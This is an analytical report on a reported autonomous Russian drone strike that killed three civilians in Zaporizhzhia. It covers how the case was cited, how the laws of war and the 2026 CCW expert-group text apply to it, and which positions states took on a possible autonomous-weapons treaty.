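Türk asked for a broader ban than Guterres and Spoljaric, who sought to prohibit some autonomous weapons and limit the rest. A prohibition on every weapon that can kill without human involvement would, taken literally, include the air-defence systems that many navies and armies already own. There is little evidence that the deaths hardened his position from June, when he had called for regulation. He said he was joining existing calls, and on 13 November he was again asking states to agree on binding rules, according to Haberler's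 *BM İnsan Hakları Yüksek Komiseri Türk, otonom silahlara acil bağlayıcı kural istedi* (2026), a Turkish news report.

Türk did not mention the November conference in the part of his speech about the deaths. The next day, the Japanese service of the news agency AFP (2026) connected the two in a story that combined his speech, the New York Times findings and the joint statement with the news that governments would decide in November whether to start negotiating a treaty. AFP also reported that 128 countries had just agreed on a text defining the weapons, and that non-governmental organisations accused the United States and Russia in particular of trying to weaken it.

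The AFP story is one of the more accurate short versions of the case because it includes both parts of the Ukrainian account, that people chose the petrol station and that the drone selected what to hit there.

### From campaign newsletter to conference week

On 12 September the Canadian peace newsletter PeaceQuest published *The AI drone that killed on its own* (Staples, 2026), which said that people had sent the drone to a petrol station, where it missed the tanks and hit a wall. Staples warned that although this drone had been trained on infrastructure, "nothing stops the next one from being trained on people". That is fair as a statement about the technology, since the same kind of software can learn to recognise a person as readily as a tank.

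Other parts of the newsletter go beyond the evidence. Staples quoted Kateryna Bondar, the think-tank researcher, calling the Nvidia chip "the best proof" that Russia was testing autonomous targeting, but the code that investigators say they read on the chip is better proof. Staples also wrote that the failure to agree on a definition of "meaningful human control", the standard that many treaty supporters want, is "exactly what let this drone carry out the attack by itself". An agreed definition would have restrained Russia only if Russia had accepted a treaty containing it and then obeyed that treaty.

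He also got the order of events wrong. Guterres and Spoljaric issued their joint statement thirteen days before Türk's speech, but in his account Türk responded swiftly to the deaths and the other two followed "days later". His account therefore presents a renewed appeal that mentions no incident as a response to this one, which makes the deaths look more influential than they were.

Staples also cited the Russian drone to question what Ukraine's allies were building. Canada and Ukraine had announced a partnership that week to build millions of drones, and he asked whether the Canadian government would apply standards for human control to their production and export.

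On 24 October, Hindustan Times' explainer *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* (2026) covered both the deaths and the conference. Its headline gave the deaths first, then noted that no treaty yet covers such weapons. The line underneath said that 128 countries would meet in Geneva the next month to decide whether to negotiate one.

The pairing is accurate but incomplete. Russia would have been free to stay out of any new protocol, but a reader could easily conclude that a yes vote in Geneva would have stopped the next such drone.

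The headline also presents the Ukrainian finding as established fact and, like Katola's, does not separate the choice of target from the deaths. The article is about a weapon without an operator, but its photograph shows a Ukrainian police officer controlling a strike drone near the front line.

Several treaty supporters spoke out in the week before the conference. On 12 November, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) opened with a broad warning that inaction would leave civilians "dangerously exposed to rapidly advancing military technologies". Türk renewed his call the next day.

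Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) made the fullest use of the case in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, published on 13 November in the online magazine Tech Policy Press. He treated the deaths as a problem of responsibility. After describing how the drone failed to clear a building and exploded near sheltering civilians, he asked, "Who intended those deaths?" He answered that the operators had "selected a target category, not a victim".

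He argued from this that nobody will be held responsible under law built around an individual's intent. He wrote that the expert group's latest text requires human control before and during use, but that once jamming cuts the link to a drone, only what people did before launch still counts. He wanted delegates to start negotiating a treaty with enforceable duties for states that field unpredictable weapons. He also wanted liability for the companies that build them, which the group's text does not mention.

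His facts are mostly careful. He included the petrol station and the crash, although he wrote that "forensic analysis showed" the drone had no link to an operator without saying whose analysis it was. But the case supports his argument less well than he suggests. The drone killed people because it flew into a building on the way, and an artillery shell that falls short also kills people nobody selected, without any software. A drone that mistook a family car for an army truck would have illustrated his point better, because its choice of target would have directly caused the deaths.

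When the conference opened on 16 November, Guterres asked delegates in a video message to "move towards negotiating a legally binding instrument", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons*. That day's Associated Press story, which KSL ran as *Killer drones face a reckoning as UN conference of nations considers rules*, described activists warning about unregulated killer drones and major powers resisting restrictions. Its lead photograph showed a Ukrainian long-range attack drone at launch.

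### Why diplomats may have said less

Türk heads a UN office and does not speak for any state. It is unclear whether Ukraine or another government raised the deaths at the UN General Assembly in October or in the conference's preparatory meetings. The press covers few of the speeches at such meetings, so underreporting may explain some of the difference in how newspapers and diplomats invoked the deaths.

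Campaigners also had reasons to be careful. The expert group's last session opened a week after the investigation appeared. A campaigner who described the Zaporizhzhia strike at the session would have broken Russia's condition about accusations against states, and could have given Russia a pretext to stop the session. Campaigners could still write about the case outside it, as Staples did.

Ukraine had a different difficulty, because a Ukrainian delegate who cited the July deaths as proof that the world needs a ban could have expected questions about Ukraine's reported field tests and the soldiers near Bakhmut. Türk mentioned the tests immediately after the Russian drone, and Castellanos-Jankiewicz mentioned the soldiers in the same sentence as the civilians in Zaporizhzhia.

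### How the case compares with the other examples

Officials and journalists most often cited wars with far more deaths. Türk's office attributed over 1,000 civilian deaths in five months to drones in Sudan, compared with three in Zaporizhzhia. But the Sudanese figure includes drone deaths regardless of whether a person or a machine chose the target. A government that opposes new rules on autonomy can therefore accept the figure and argue that the deaths call for better compliance with existing law.

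Gaza raises a similar problem. Reuters listed it among the places where armies had used "semi-autonomous" weapons with help from AI. The draft definition excludes systems in which a person approves the targets, so Gaza is a stronger argument for concern about automated advice in war than for the treaty under discussion.

The Bakhmut attack is closer to the fear that Guterres and Spoljaric described, since the drones were apparently allowed to attack anyone they found. But the victims were soldiers, whom the laws of war generally allow an enemy to attack, and the account comes from a manufacturer describing its own product. The evidence from Zaporizhzhia is stronger and the victims were civilians, but the drone was probably not aiming at people.

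Few participants in the debate still cited the Libyan case of 2020. Guterres, Spoljaric and Staples did not mention it, and Castellanos-Jankiewicz wrote that the drones near Bakhmut were "probably" the first to kill autonomously.

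## Do the laws of war already cover such a strike, and what would new rules add?

International humanitarian law already forbids attacking a petrol station that serves only civilians, whether a pilot or a computer steers the drone. If an army also refuelled at the station, whether the attack was lawful depends on what the operators knew about the place, the people near it and the drone's reliability. The Red Cross has proposed a limit on targets that would have prohibited the attack even in that case. The text that the CCW's expert group adopted in September 2026 adds much less to existing law, and the United States and Russia reportedly stripped several safeguards from it on the last day of talks.

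### Choosing the petrol station

Most of the relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that binds both Russia and Ukraine. Its rule of distinction allows attacks only on fighters and military objectives. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage at the time.

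A barracks is a military objective by nature, and a petrol station can become one through use, for example if army trucks regularly fill up there. If attackers are unsure whether a normally civilian object is being used militarily, they must treat it as civilian.

Accounts of the Zaporizhzhia strike mention damaged cars but no military use of the station. If the station had no military use, and the operators had no good reason to think it did, they broke the rule of distinction when they set the drone's course, before its software did anything. A pilot attacking the same station would have broken it too. Which propane tank the software chose makes no legal difference, because every tank at a civilian station is a civilian object.

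The operators may have believed that Ukrainian forces used the station. Lawyers judge attackers on the information reasonably available to them, so an honest mistake is not automatically a violation. Establishing what the operators believed would require Russian targeting records. Ukraine claims that Russian drone units had orders to hit petrol stations, trucks, buses and cars. Such orders would be evidence against an honest mistake, because soldiers who attack a whole category of civilian objects are not checking what each one is used for.

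### Expected harm and precautions

If the station was a military objective, the attack also had to be proportionate. Attackers may not go ahead if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. The test depends on what they expected, so the actual toll of three deaths does not by itself show whether there was a violation.

The drone's autonomy makes this comparison harder. A pilot can weigh the harm from hitting a particular tank, but the people who launched the Molniya did not know which tank it would pick. A careful planner would have had to assume it would pick the one where a strike would do the most harm.

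Attackers must also do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm, and call off an attack if they learn that the target is civilian or that the harm would be excessive. Nobody could call off the Molniya, but that alone does not make it illegal, since nobody can call back an artillery shell either. However, a shell lands quickly, while a small propeller-driven drone takes long enough for people to arrive at a place that was empty at launch. If a weapon has no link to its users, they must therefore take nearly all their precautions while planning the attack.

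The drone's crash into a building near the station raises the separate question of whether its operators took adequate precautions. They had loaded pictures of the terrain, so they knew something about the route. If trials had shown that these drones often hit buildings, flying one through a residential area was probably a failure to take such precautions. If the drones had performed well until then, the deaths could have been a lawful accident, provided that the station was a military objective. Only the Russian side knows what its tests had shown.

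### Reviewing the weapon

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to check new weapons for legality. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) reminded the expert group of this in March, when delegates discussed whether their text should require such reviews. The duty begins when a state studies or develops a weapon, so it applies to an experimental drone. But governments don't have to publish their reviews, and no outside body checks them. It is not publicly known whether Russia reviewed the Molniya's software.

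The software reportedly looked for propane tanks, and a competent reviewer would have seen that a tank at an army depot can look the same as one at a filling station. The drone can therefore comply with the rule of distinction only if people send it to places where every matching object is a lawful target. The reviewer could have approved it for isolated military fuel depots and forbidden its use in cities.

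So the weapon is probably not illegal in itself, and even a good review would have left the decisive choice to the people who launch it. Software also changes faster than hardware, and engineers can retrain the same drone on a different kind of object, which makes it a different weapon for legal purposes. The expert group's December 2025 draft asked states to review any modification that significantly affects how a weapon finds and attacks targets.

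### Who is responsible for the deaths

Russia is responsible under international law for what its armed forces do and owes compensation for their violations, even if nobody can show that a particular soldier intended the deaths.

Criminal responsibility requires more. Deliberately attacking a civilian object is a war crime, and both whoever chose the petrol station as a target and whoever gave the order can be implicated. Commanders can also be guilty if they knew or should have known about their subordinates' crimes and did not try to prevent or punish them. In 2024 the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for four senior Russians, including former defence minister Sergei Shoigu, over strikes on Ukraine's power grid. Those cases concern the choice of targets, and prosecutors could treat an attack on a petrol station the same way.

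Castellanos-Jankiewicz's worry that nobody will answer for such deaths is therefore overstated for Zaporizhzhia, at least as a matter of law. It is more serious when people choose a lawful target and the software makes a mistake. Suppose operators send a drone to destroy army trucks and it dives at a school bus. Nobody intended to hit the bus, so a prosecutor who has to prove intent may have no one to charge. The state would still be responsible, but claims against states seldom lead to anyone being punished.

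Some governments want human control in the text partly for this reason. According to a United Nations transcript, one delegation told the expert group that such control is "necessary to determine who would be legally responsible" for a violation or war crime.

### Whether existing law is enough

Governments broadly agree that the existing rules apply. The UN General Assembly's December 2025 resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* affirmed that the UN Charter, humanitarian law and human rights law all apply to autonomous weapons. Governments disagree about whether they need anything more.

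A week after the expert group finished, Russia's delegate told the states preparing the November conference that humanitarian law is "fully applicable" and that Russia saw no convincing arguments for additional restrictions, according to the United Nations transcript. The delegate accepted that human control helps ensure compliance, but wanted each state to decide what form that control takes.

The Zaporizhzhia strike gives this position some support, because existing rules cover every step of it and the most likely violation was a human decision to attack a civilian place. A government that ignores the ban on attacking civilian objects might well ignore a rule about software too.

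Treaty supporters reply that the existing rules assume a person who can judge the actual attack. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules*, a legal news report on the August appeal by António Guterres and Mirjana Spoljaric, describes situations that a machine may fail to judge: a fighter surrenders, a wounded soldier is no longer taking part, or civilians are in the area. Someone who launches an autonomous weapon has to judge the attack in advance, without seeing the changes that a soldier on the spot could notice.

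Existing law sets no limit on how far ahead of a strike commanders can make the legal judgments it requires. A commander who sends a drone to a single depot ten minutes away and one who releases a hundred drones to search a province for two days could both claim to have considered distinction, proportionality and precautions before launch. A new agreement could set limits on time, area and targets, or at least require commanders to set them.

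A treaty could also make national rules more uniform. Austria told the preparatory meeting that a "myriad of national approaches" could undermine the law. A state can change its own rules without anyone else's agreement. The Pentagon's 2023 directive requires appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force, but President Trump ordered an update in June 2026 that had not appeared by late September, according to *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), a report by the Indian news agency IANS.

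The supporters have the better argument about weapons that search a wide area, but their argument is weaker for a drone that people sent to one address, because those people could have found out in advance what was there.

### Could these weapons spare civilians?

The Russian delegate also claimed that autonomous weapons have "big advantages" and can significantly reduce harm. The transcript contains no figures or examples to support this. El País noted that some experts also consider such weapons safer.

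There is a reasonable case that autonomous weapons could harm fewer civilians than piloted ones. Software does not panic or take revenge. An unmanned weapon can hold its fire when a frightened soldier might shoot, because nobody's life depends on shooting first. Jamming can also make a piloted drone crash at random, while an autonomous one can continue to its target. Testing the claim would mean comparing civilian casualties from the same drone, with and without a pilot, against the same kinds of target.

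The ICRC has dismissed promises of more humane weapons, pointing to "widespread and indiscriminate devastation" in today's most technologically advanced wars. Its warning about sales claims is fair, but people chose many of the targets in those wars, so the devastation does not show whether autonomous weapons would be more humane than ones people control. The Zaporizhzhia crash does not show this either, because a single failure cannot establish how often autonomous drones fail or whether piloted ones fail more often.

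Greater accuracy also helps civilians only if the target is lawful. A more accurate Molniya would have missed the building and hit a propane tank at a petrol station, which might have killed more people.

### What the Red Cross wants

The Red Cross does not want to ban every autonomous weapon. It proposes two prohibitions and a set of restrictions on the rest.

One prohibition would cover weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. A drone that keeps learning in flight and begins to attack new kinds of object is an obvious example. The Molniya is a borderline case. Its operators apparently knew what kind of object it would search for and where, but not which tank it would target or whether it would get past the surrounding buildings. They could predict its effects fairly well if "effects" means the general result, but not if it means who would be near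 the explosion.

The other prohibition would cover weapons that target people, which the ICRC's (2026) working paper for the expert group's last session describes as systems "designed or used to target humans directly". This rule would probably not have applied to a drone looking for propane tanks, unless the unpublished list of objects in its code includes people. In that case, the drone would count as designed to target people, whatever it was looking for on 6 July.

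A drone that looks for cars or buildings raises the same difficulty. A family in a car is in the same danger whether the software recognises the car or the people in it, but a ban on targeting humans directly might apply only if it recognises the people. Drafters could close this gap by banning attacks on vehicles and buildings that normally contain civilians.

The proposed restrictions would do more to close the gap. The ICRC wants limits on the types of targets and on the area, duration, situations and scale of use. In its August paper, it adds that autonomous weapons should attack only objects that are military objectives by nature. That rule would have prohibited the Zaporizhzhia strike even if Ukrainian army trucks filled up at the station every day, because a petrol station is never a military objective by nature.

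Under this limit, investigators could establish a violation from where the drone was going, without needing to know what the operators believed. But armies could no longer use autonomous weapons against a house that enemy troops had taken over or a bridge on a supply route, although existing law can permit attacks on both. They could still attack them with piloted drones, but enemy jamming often makes those unusable.

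### The September 2026 report

The expert group's report is more modest. The group formally adopted it on 4 September, but Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says the talks ended in the early hours of the next day. The dates differ because the chair, Robert in den Bosch, proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic device for finishing after a deadline.

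According to In den Bosch's summary for the preparatory meeting, the report describes what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon and affirms that humanitarian law and related prohibitions apply. It requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law, and sets out how people should exercise them. It also includes measures to reduce risk over a weapon's lifetime and keep people accountable.

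The text is not binding. France reminded the group on 3 September that it was not a treaty, according to a United Nations transcript. The next day, Turkey stated for the record that "must" in the text reflects only obligations a state already has, and that the references to human judgement create no new legal standards.

The definition is the part that fits the Zaporizhzhia drone best. According to the United Nations transcript of the session, In den Bosch explained before the adoption that the definition depends on what a system "is capable of", whatever its designers intended. A system is covered if people give it a class of targets and it determines which objects in that class to attack. On this reading, code showing that the drone could pick a tank would be enough to bring it under the definition, without proof that it had already picked one when it crashed.

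Russia could still argue that the propane tanks at one petrol station were a "specific group of targets", which the final wording treats differently from a class. In den Bosch described such a group as one that the personnel themselves had determined, for example a particular enemy formation. Russia's argument would be hard to sustain if the software would have attacked any propane tank in view, but the operators' exact instructions would matter.

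The December 2025 draft had been more specific about control. States were to limit the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of attacks, and to prevent a weapon from significantly changing its mission without human intervention. They were also to make sure they could deactivate the weapon in time, or that it would destroy or disable itself. They were to use it only against military objects within a defined perimeter. The draft used the word "should" for most of these measures.

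The wording on human control may also have shifted. The December draft required "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Delegates paid particular attention to this phrase in 2025, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. In September both the Turkish delegate and the chair spoke of "control and human judgment". In that order, "human" may describe only the judgment and not the control. Human Rights Watch still read the final text as requiring human control, so the change may mean little, but delegates who wanted more room for autonomy could use the later wording.

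### What came out of the text

Some of the weakening was the chair's own decision, made openly. The December draft said that states "shall refrain" from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law. The chair, In den Bosch, removed the corresponding paragraph before the session of 3 September. He said that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might weaken duties that states already have. Austria and Brazil regretted the removal. He also softened a passage requiring that a weapon's use and effects be understood, which now says only that they can be understood.

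The larger cuts came on the final day. *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026), by the Ukrainian outlet NV, summarises a Washington Post report of 26 September that US and Russian diplomats had spent roughly 15 hours removing safeguards behind closed doors. The US and Russia each had about ten lawyers there, nearly twice as many people as other delegations had sent, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up. IANS adds that the organisers had switched off the UN cameras and asked civil society observers to leave.

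According to the Post, the two countries removed requirements that weapons be "predictable" and "reliable", that ethics be considered, and that people check military targets identified by AI before an attack. Human Rights Watch had already reported the cuts on predictability, reliability and ethics, along with others, including explainability and traceability, which help investigators find out why a system chose a target and who was responsible. The final text also no longer mentions design and development, and it covers only humanitarian law instead of international law as a whole.

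The evidence for the different cuts varies. The Post relied on three people familiar with the talks and on documents, while Human Rights Watch blamed "certain states, including Russia and the United States". Austria publicly confirmed that "a few delegations" had brought fundamental changes at the last minute, but did not name the delegations. The Post's account is the only evidence that the human check on targets was cut. The US State Department and the Russian foreign ministry did not answer the newspaper's questions.

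Asharq Al-Awsat's *States Reach Agreement at Autonomous Weapons Talks in Geneva* describes the US aims more mildly, reporting that Washington wanted flexibility, including on human judgement. In den Bosch reported on 3 September that some delegations also objected on legal grounds, because they did not think certain terms in the draft were agreed in humanitarian law or had a shared interpretation. He kept the passage because many other delegations valued it, and added an explanation of the terms. The objection has some merit for a word like "reliable", which means little without an acceptable failure rate, but delegates could have refined the explanation instead of deleting the terms.

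The most puzzling deletion is the human check on targets. Taken literally, the requirement would have banned autonomous weapons, because a weapon is not autonomous if a person checks each target before it attacks. A text that only restricts these weapons could hardly have contained such a ban, so the drafters may have meant the rule for software that recommends targets to officers, or for checks on the target profile before launch. If they meant only the profile, the Molniya's operators could have complied by approving "propane tanks" in advance.

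Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch told the Post that the changes could let machines "make life-and-death decisions without human control". Her warning overstates the immediate effect, because the stronger text would not have bound anyone either. The cuts matter more for any later negotiations, because states that want the safeguards back would have to persuade the same two governments, under a rule that lets either one refuse.

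### The rules applied to the drone

The table applies existing law, the December draft, the reported cuts and the Red Cross proposals to the Ukrainian account of the strike.

| Rule | Status | Result for the Zaporizhzhia drone |
|---|---|---|
| Do not attack civilian objects | Existing law, repeated in the December draft | Violation, unless the station had a military use or the operators reasonably believed so |
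| Do not use a weapon if users cannot anticipate and limit its effects | December draft, based on existing law | Depends on what earlier trials had shown |
| Limit target types, area, duration and number of attacks | December draft | Probably satisfied: one address and one explosion |
| Deactivate in time, or self-destruct | December draft | No radio link, but a self-destruct mechanism would be enough |
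| Use only against military objects in a defined perimeter | December draft | The station was a defined area, but probably not a military object |
| Check targets identified by AI | Reportedly cut in September | Violation if people had to check the individual tank |
| Be predictable and reliable | Cut in September | Doubtful after the crash, but one failure is not a failure rate |
| Be explainable and traceable | Cut in September | Unclear: investigators read the code but have reported no flight log |
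| Do not target people | Red Cross proposal | Probably no violation |
| Attack only objects that are military by nature | Red Cross proposal | Violation |

The drone largely complies with the rules written specifically for autonomous weapons, because it flew to one place, looked for a particular kind of object and could explode only once. Limits on area and duration would restrain a swarm that searches a province, but they would allow this attack. The rules that prohibit it mostly concern what the target was.

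Traceability is the most useful of the deleted safeguards for a case like this one, because a flight record could show whether the drone had chosen a target before it hit the wall. Investigators now have only what they can recover from the drone's computer, which the builders accidentally left unencrypted.

### A treaty without Russia

No treaty agreed in November 2026 could have prevented an attack in July, and Russia could have stayed out of an earlier one.

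Dutch defence minister Ruben Brekelmans has called military AI a "prisoner's dilemma", in which countries support responsible use in principle but fear a disadvantage if their adversaries ignore the rules, according to the technology outlet BTW Media. Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* describes the same fear of limits that "a less conscientious enemy" could exploit. Michael Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, warned in February 2026 that negotiations could become "disconnected from on-the-ground realities", as quoted in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, an article from the Canadian think tank CIGI.

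In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they would leave the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, because they feared a Russian attack and Russia had never joined. States may also leave a treaty banning autonomous weapons once they face an enemy that uses them.

The ICRC replies that treaties have successfully banned or restricted blinding lasers, biological and chemical weapons, landmines and cluster munitions. These treaties did change what their members do. For example, states in the landmine treaty destroyed tens of millions of stockpiled mines. But Russia has used landmines and cluster munitions in Ukraine, so the precedents are better evidence that treaties restrain their members than that they affect Russia.

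Autonomy is also harder to monitor than mines. The same cheap computer can navigate a drone or choose its target, and an inspector cannot tell from the outside which it does. A government could also show inspectors one version of the software and install another before launch. Limits on targets are easier to enforce, because after an attack investigators can often see what a drone hit or where it was heading.

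A treaty might still affect Russia indirectly by making it harder for Russia to get weapons from member states. On 3 September, Armenia asked the expert group to address the transfer and diversion of autonomous military technology, and regretted that the revised draft did not. Even a strong transfer rule might have made no difference in Zaporizhzhia, because the drone's computer was an ordinary civilian product. Export controls are the main way to stop such parts.

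Over many years, a widely accepted treaty can also help form customary law, which binds even states that never signed the treaty. Russia could try to avoid being bound by objecting consistently from the start. Turkey has already stated on record that accepting the September text does not mean it regards the rules as settled custom.

So a treaty without Russia would probably have changed nothing about this strike. The stronger reason for one is its effect on the many countries and manufacturers that have not yet decided how much to leave to software. Ukraine would face the hardest choice. If it joined and Russia did not, Ukraine might have to give up the kind of drones it has been testing in Crimea, which choose their own targets, while Russia kept launching them at Zaporizhzhia.

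## Which states took which positions, and why?

Almost every government that spoke before the conference, including Russia, wanted the talks on autonomous weapons to continue. They disagreed about whether the next mandate should commit them to negotiating a treaty, and how long the work should take. Seven states wanted a binding protocol within a year, while the United States proposed five years of work towards a non-binding text. Russia wanted the expert group to keep discussing the subject and saw no need for new restrictions.

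Ukraine was reportedly willing to accept a new protocol, but it did not speak in the main debates of the preparatory meeting in September. It also had not joined the 44 states that called for negotiations a year before the conference.

### The rival proposals

Governments gave their fullest explanations at that preparatory meeting, held the week after the expert group finished. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* (2026) is an unofficial machine transcript of the first day's debate, and another UN transcript with the same title covers the second day. A paper from Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) lists the 44 states that were already calling for negotiations in November 2025.

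The Guardian gives the fullest account of states' positions at the conference. Bot Mutiny, a website that covers AI, summarised the newspaper's reports in *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026) and *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). Jurist names the same seven states as leaders of the push for a binding protocol. The September speeches are better evidence of a government's reasons, but they came two months before the final bargaining.

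| State | Outcome wanted | Deadline | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Panama | Binding protocol | One year | Bot Mutiny, Jurist |
| 50 states, including France, Germany and Italy | Strict mandate to negotiate | Draft protocol in 2027 | Bot Mutiny |
| Peru | Binding protocol | Two years | Peru's proposal |
| Britain, France, Germany | A new mandate building on the September text; reportedly a non-binding agreement | None named | United Nations, Bot Mutiny |
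| Japan, South Korea | Further talks in the CCW; reportedly a non-binding text | None named | United Nations, Bot Mutiny |
| United States | Non-binding text | Five years | Bot Mutiny, Jurist |
| Russia | Further discussion, no new restrictions | None | United Nations |
| Israel | Further discussion | None | United Nations |
| India | Further deliberation and exchange of national practice | "Sufficient time" | United Nations |
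| China | New rules, under a mandate everyone accepts | None named | United Nations |
| Pakistan | Negotiations on an instrument | None named | Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland |
| Turkey | A mandate based on the September text; reportedly a non-binding result | None named | United Nations, Bot Mutiny |
| Ukraine | Reportedly supportive of a protocol, or willing to accept one | None reported | Bot Mutiny |
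| Iran (not a CCW party) | Reportedly the same as Ukraine | None reported | Bot Mutiny |

France and Germany appear twice because the reports about them differ.

### Why seven states wanted a treaty within a year

The seven set out their proposal in working paper WP.7 for the conference. They argued mainly that more discussion would achieve nothing. In September Austria said that "another deliberative mandate will not solve any outstanding issues", and Ireland said that renewing the old mandate "would run counter to the needs of the moment". Panama also objected to the cost, and wanted to cut the group's meetings to five days at most if the conference merely repeated the existing mandate.

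The Red Cross, which attends as an observer, made the same point. Its delegate told the United Nations meeting that the old mandate was "finished, concluded, finalised and done". The delegate said the only sensible next step was to create the instrument, since the expert group had now written its elements.

The seven states also believed they were acting late. Brazil's delegate told the conference that these were "not weapons of the future", because armies were already using them. New Zealand argued that a binding instrument would give states common obligations and make them more likely to comply with the laws of war.

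The weakness of the September text was a problem for this plan. Brazil, Ireland and Mexico all complained that it had lost safeguards, and a state might reasonably hesitate to build a treaty on what remained. Ireland argued that governments could settle the outstanding issues during the negotiations. The United States, by contrast, wanted experts to work on them further.

One year is a short time to negotiate a treaty, but supporters planned to meet far more often than the expert group had. The Ireland-led proposal that the Guardian described in early November provided for 25 days of sessions in 2027, split into three meetings, while the expert group had met for 30 days in three years. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the treaties banning cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, told the newspaper that states can negotiate a treaty within 15 months. Those treaties are an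 imperfect guide, because the United States, Russia and China stayed out of both.

Many other states asked for negotiations in September, some for their own reasons. The Philippines objected to leaving the subject mainly to "the great military powers". The Palestinian delegate said that developers test such technologies mostly on people in the Global South, including Palestinians, and then market them as "battle-tested". Sri Lanka wanted a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly. Cuba wanted to ban all lethal autonomous weapons and regulate semi-autonomous ones.

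Norway and Switzerland both wanted a binding treaty but were willing to combine it with softer commitments. Norway suggested a mixture of prohibitions, regulations and guidelines. A reluctant government might accept as a guideline something it would refuse as law. Norway also recalled that the mandates for Protocol V, on unexploded munitions, had provided for separate expert meetings alongside the negotiations.

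### States that put agreement first

Peru proposed a two-year process that would also have led to a binding protocol, giving reluctant governments a year more than the plan of the seven. Its ambassador chaired the conference committee responsible for autonomous weapons, and in September its delegation had already been looking for a middle way, a mandate that would allow real progress and still win broad support. It accepted that states disagreed about the legal form and treated this as a reason to keep talking.

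In September, Britain's delegate asked for a mandate that could "command broad support" and preserve the consensus the expert group had just reached. According to Bot Mutiny, Britain did not back the 22 October call for a strict negotiating mandate. It has argued in the past that existing law is enough.

In November the Guardian listed Britain, Japan and South Korea among the states that resisted a binding law and advocated a non-binding agreement. In September neither Japan nor South Korea had ruled one out. Japan told the United Nations meeting that it wanted norms to be "both universal and effective" and talks to stay in the CCW because the major powers belong to it. South Korea also wanted all major states involved and warned that competing sets of talks would make the work less coherent.

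Singapore explained this position most clearly. Its delegate said that many would consider a binding instrument the "gold standard", but that a premature one would not deserve the name. The treaty would hardly be effective if the states best able to build and use autonomous weapons stayed out. This is a serious objection to any treaty that Russia and the United States refuse to join, but accepting it would also let those same states decide when a treaty stops being premature.

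### Did France and Germany change sides?

The Guardian reported that France and Germany joined the 50 states that called on 22 October for a strict negotiating mandate. A month later, it named both among the countries that resisted being bound by a new law and advocated a non-binding agreement instead.

The two reports can both be true. France and Germany could want negotiations to start in 2027 without having decided whether the result should be legally binding, because a negotiating mandate only commits a government to taking part in talks. A government would have to follow the resulting treaty's rules only if it joined the treaty.

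France's and Germany's earlier statements fit this explanation. Both were among the 44 states behind the November 2025 paper, which called for negotiations on an "instrument", a word that leaves open whether the result would be legally binding. In September France said that the next mandate "could be a mandate for negotiations of a future instrument", but that France would work with others on a mandate that could win consensus. Germany asked for further work on a "meaningful instrument" and did not say whether it should be binding.

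The Ireland-led plan would have produced a draft protocol, and a protocol is a treaty. It is unclear whether all 50 states had endorsed that part of the plan. If they had, France and Germany had agreed to help draft a binding text, and their reported preference for a non-binding one in November was a retreat. They may have lowered their aims in the hope of an agreement with Russia and the United States. Even so, they had not promised to be bound by the result when they signed the October call.

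According to Bot Mutiny, the Guardian's November report also said that European and NATO states had expressed support for or openness to a new protocol. France and Germany are both European members of NATO, so it is too simple to count either as an opponent of a treaty.

France also wanted a narrower ban than some of its partners did, under a mandate that "bans completely autonomous weapons systems" and regulates those with autonomous functions. How much this would prohibit depends on what counts as "completely" autonomous. A drone like the one in Zaporizhzhia, which people send to a chosen address, might only be regulated. France also wanted experts to keep working on several subjects missing from the September text, including how far a weapon may change the limits of its own mission.

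### The United States: more time and no treaty

The American proposal would have continued work until about 2031, when the next review conference is due. Docherty dismissed the five-year timetable, but the United States had given detailed reasons in September for wanting a longer process.

The US delegate told the preparatory meeting that on some issues the expert group "simply needs more time". The group had not agreed, for example, on when and how a state must review a weapon it has modified. The United States wanted a mandate lasting several years, with more sessions each year and subgroups for particular legal or technical questions. It also wanted governments to tell one another, voluntarily, how they apply the laws of war to these weapons. The delegate argued that this would build confidence and help the group keep up with new technology.

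These suggestions are sensible, and most would also be useful in treaty negotiations, but they are not reasons to make the result non-binding. The delegate also did not mention that US diplomats had reportedly helped remove safeguards from the text days earlier, which left more for a future group to settle.

A desire for flexibility better explains the US position. According to the Guardian, the United States largely prefers to let each state impose its own controls in line with existing law. That would allow the Pentagon to change its rules as its weapons change. In September, the US delegate praised the new definition of autonomous weapons for being "flexible and clear".

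The United States has a growing stake in autonomous weapons, though its delegate did not mention military need or rivals. On 30 September Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of a report in The Intercept. During the week of the conference, the United States said that President Trump and President Xi of China had discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons, but it remained reluctant to accept a binding treaty.

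### Russia and Israel

In September Russia's delegate welcomed the expert group's report and asked for a new mandate, but wanted the group to remain "a forum for discussions". The delegate called the CCW, where Russia can block any decision, the best possible platform and said that taking the subject to any other forum would be counterproductive.

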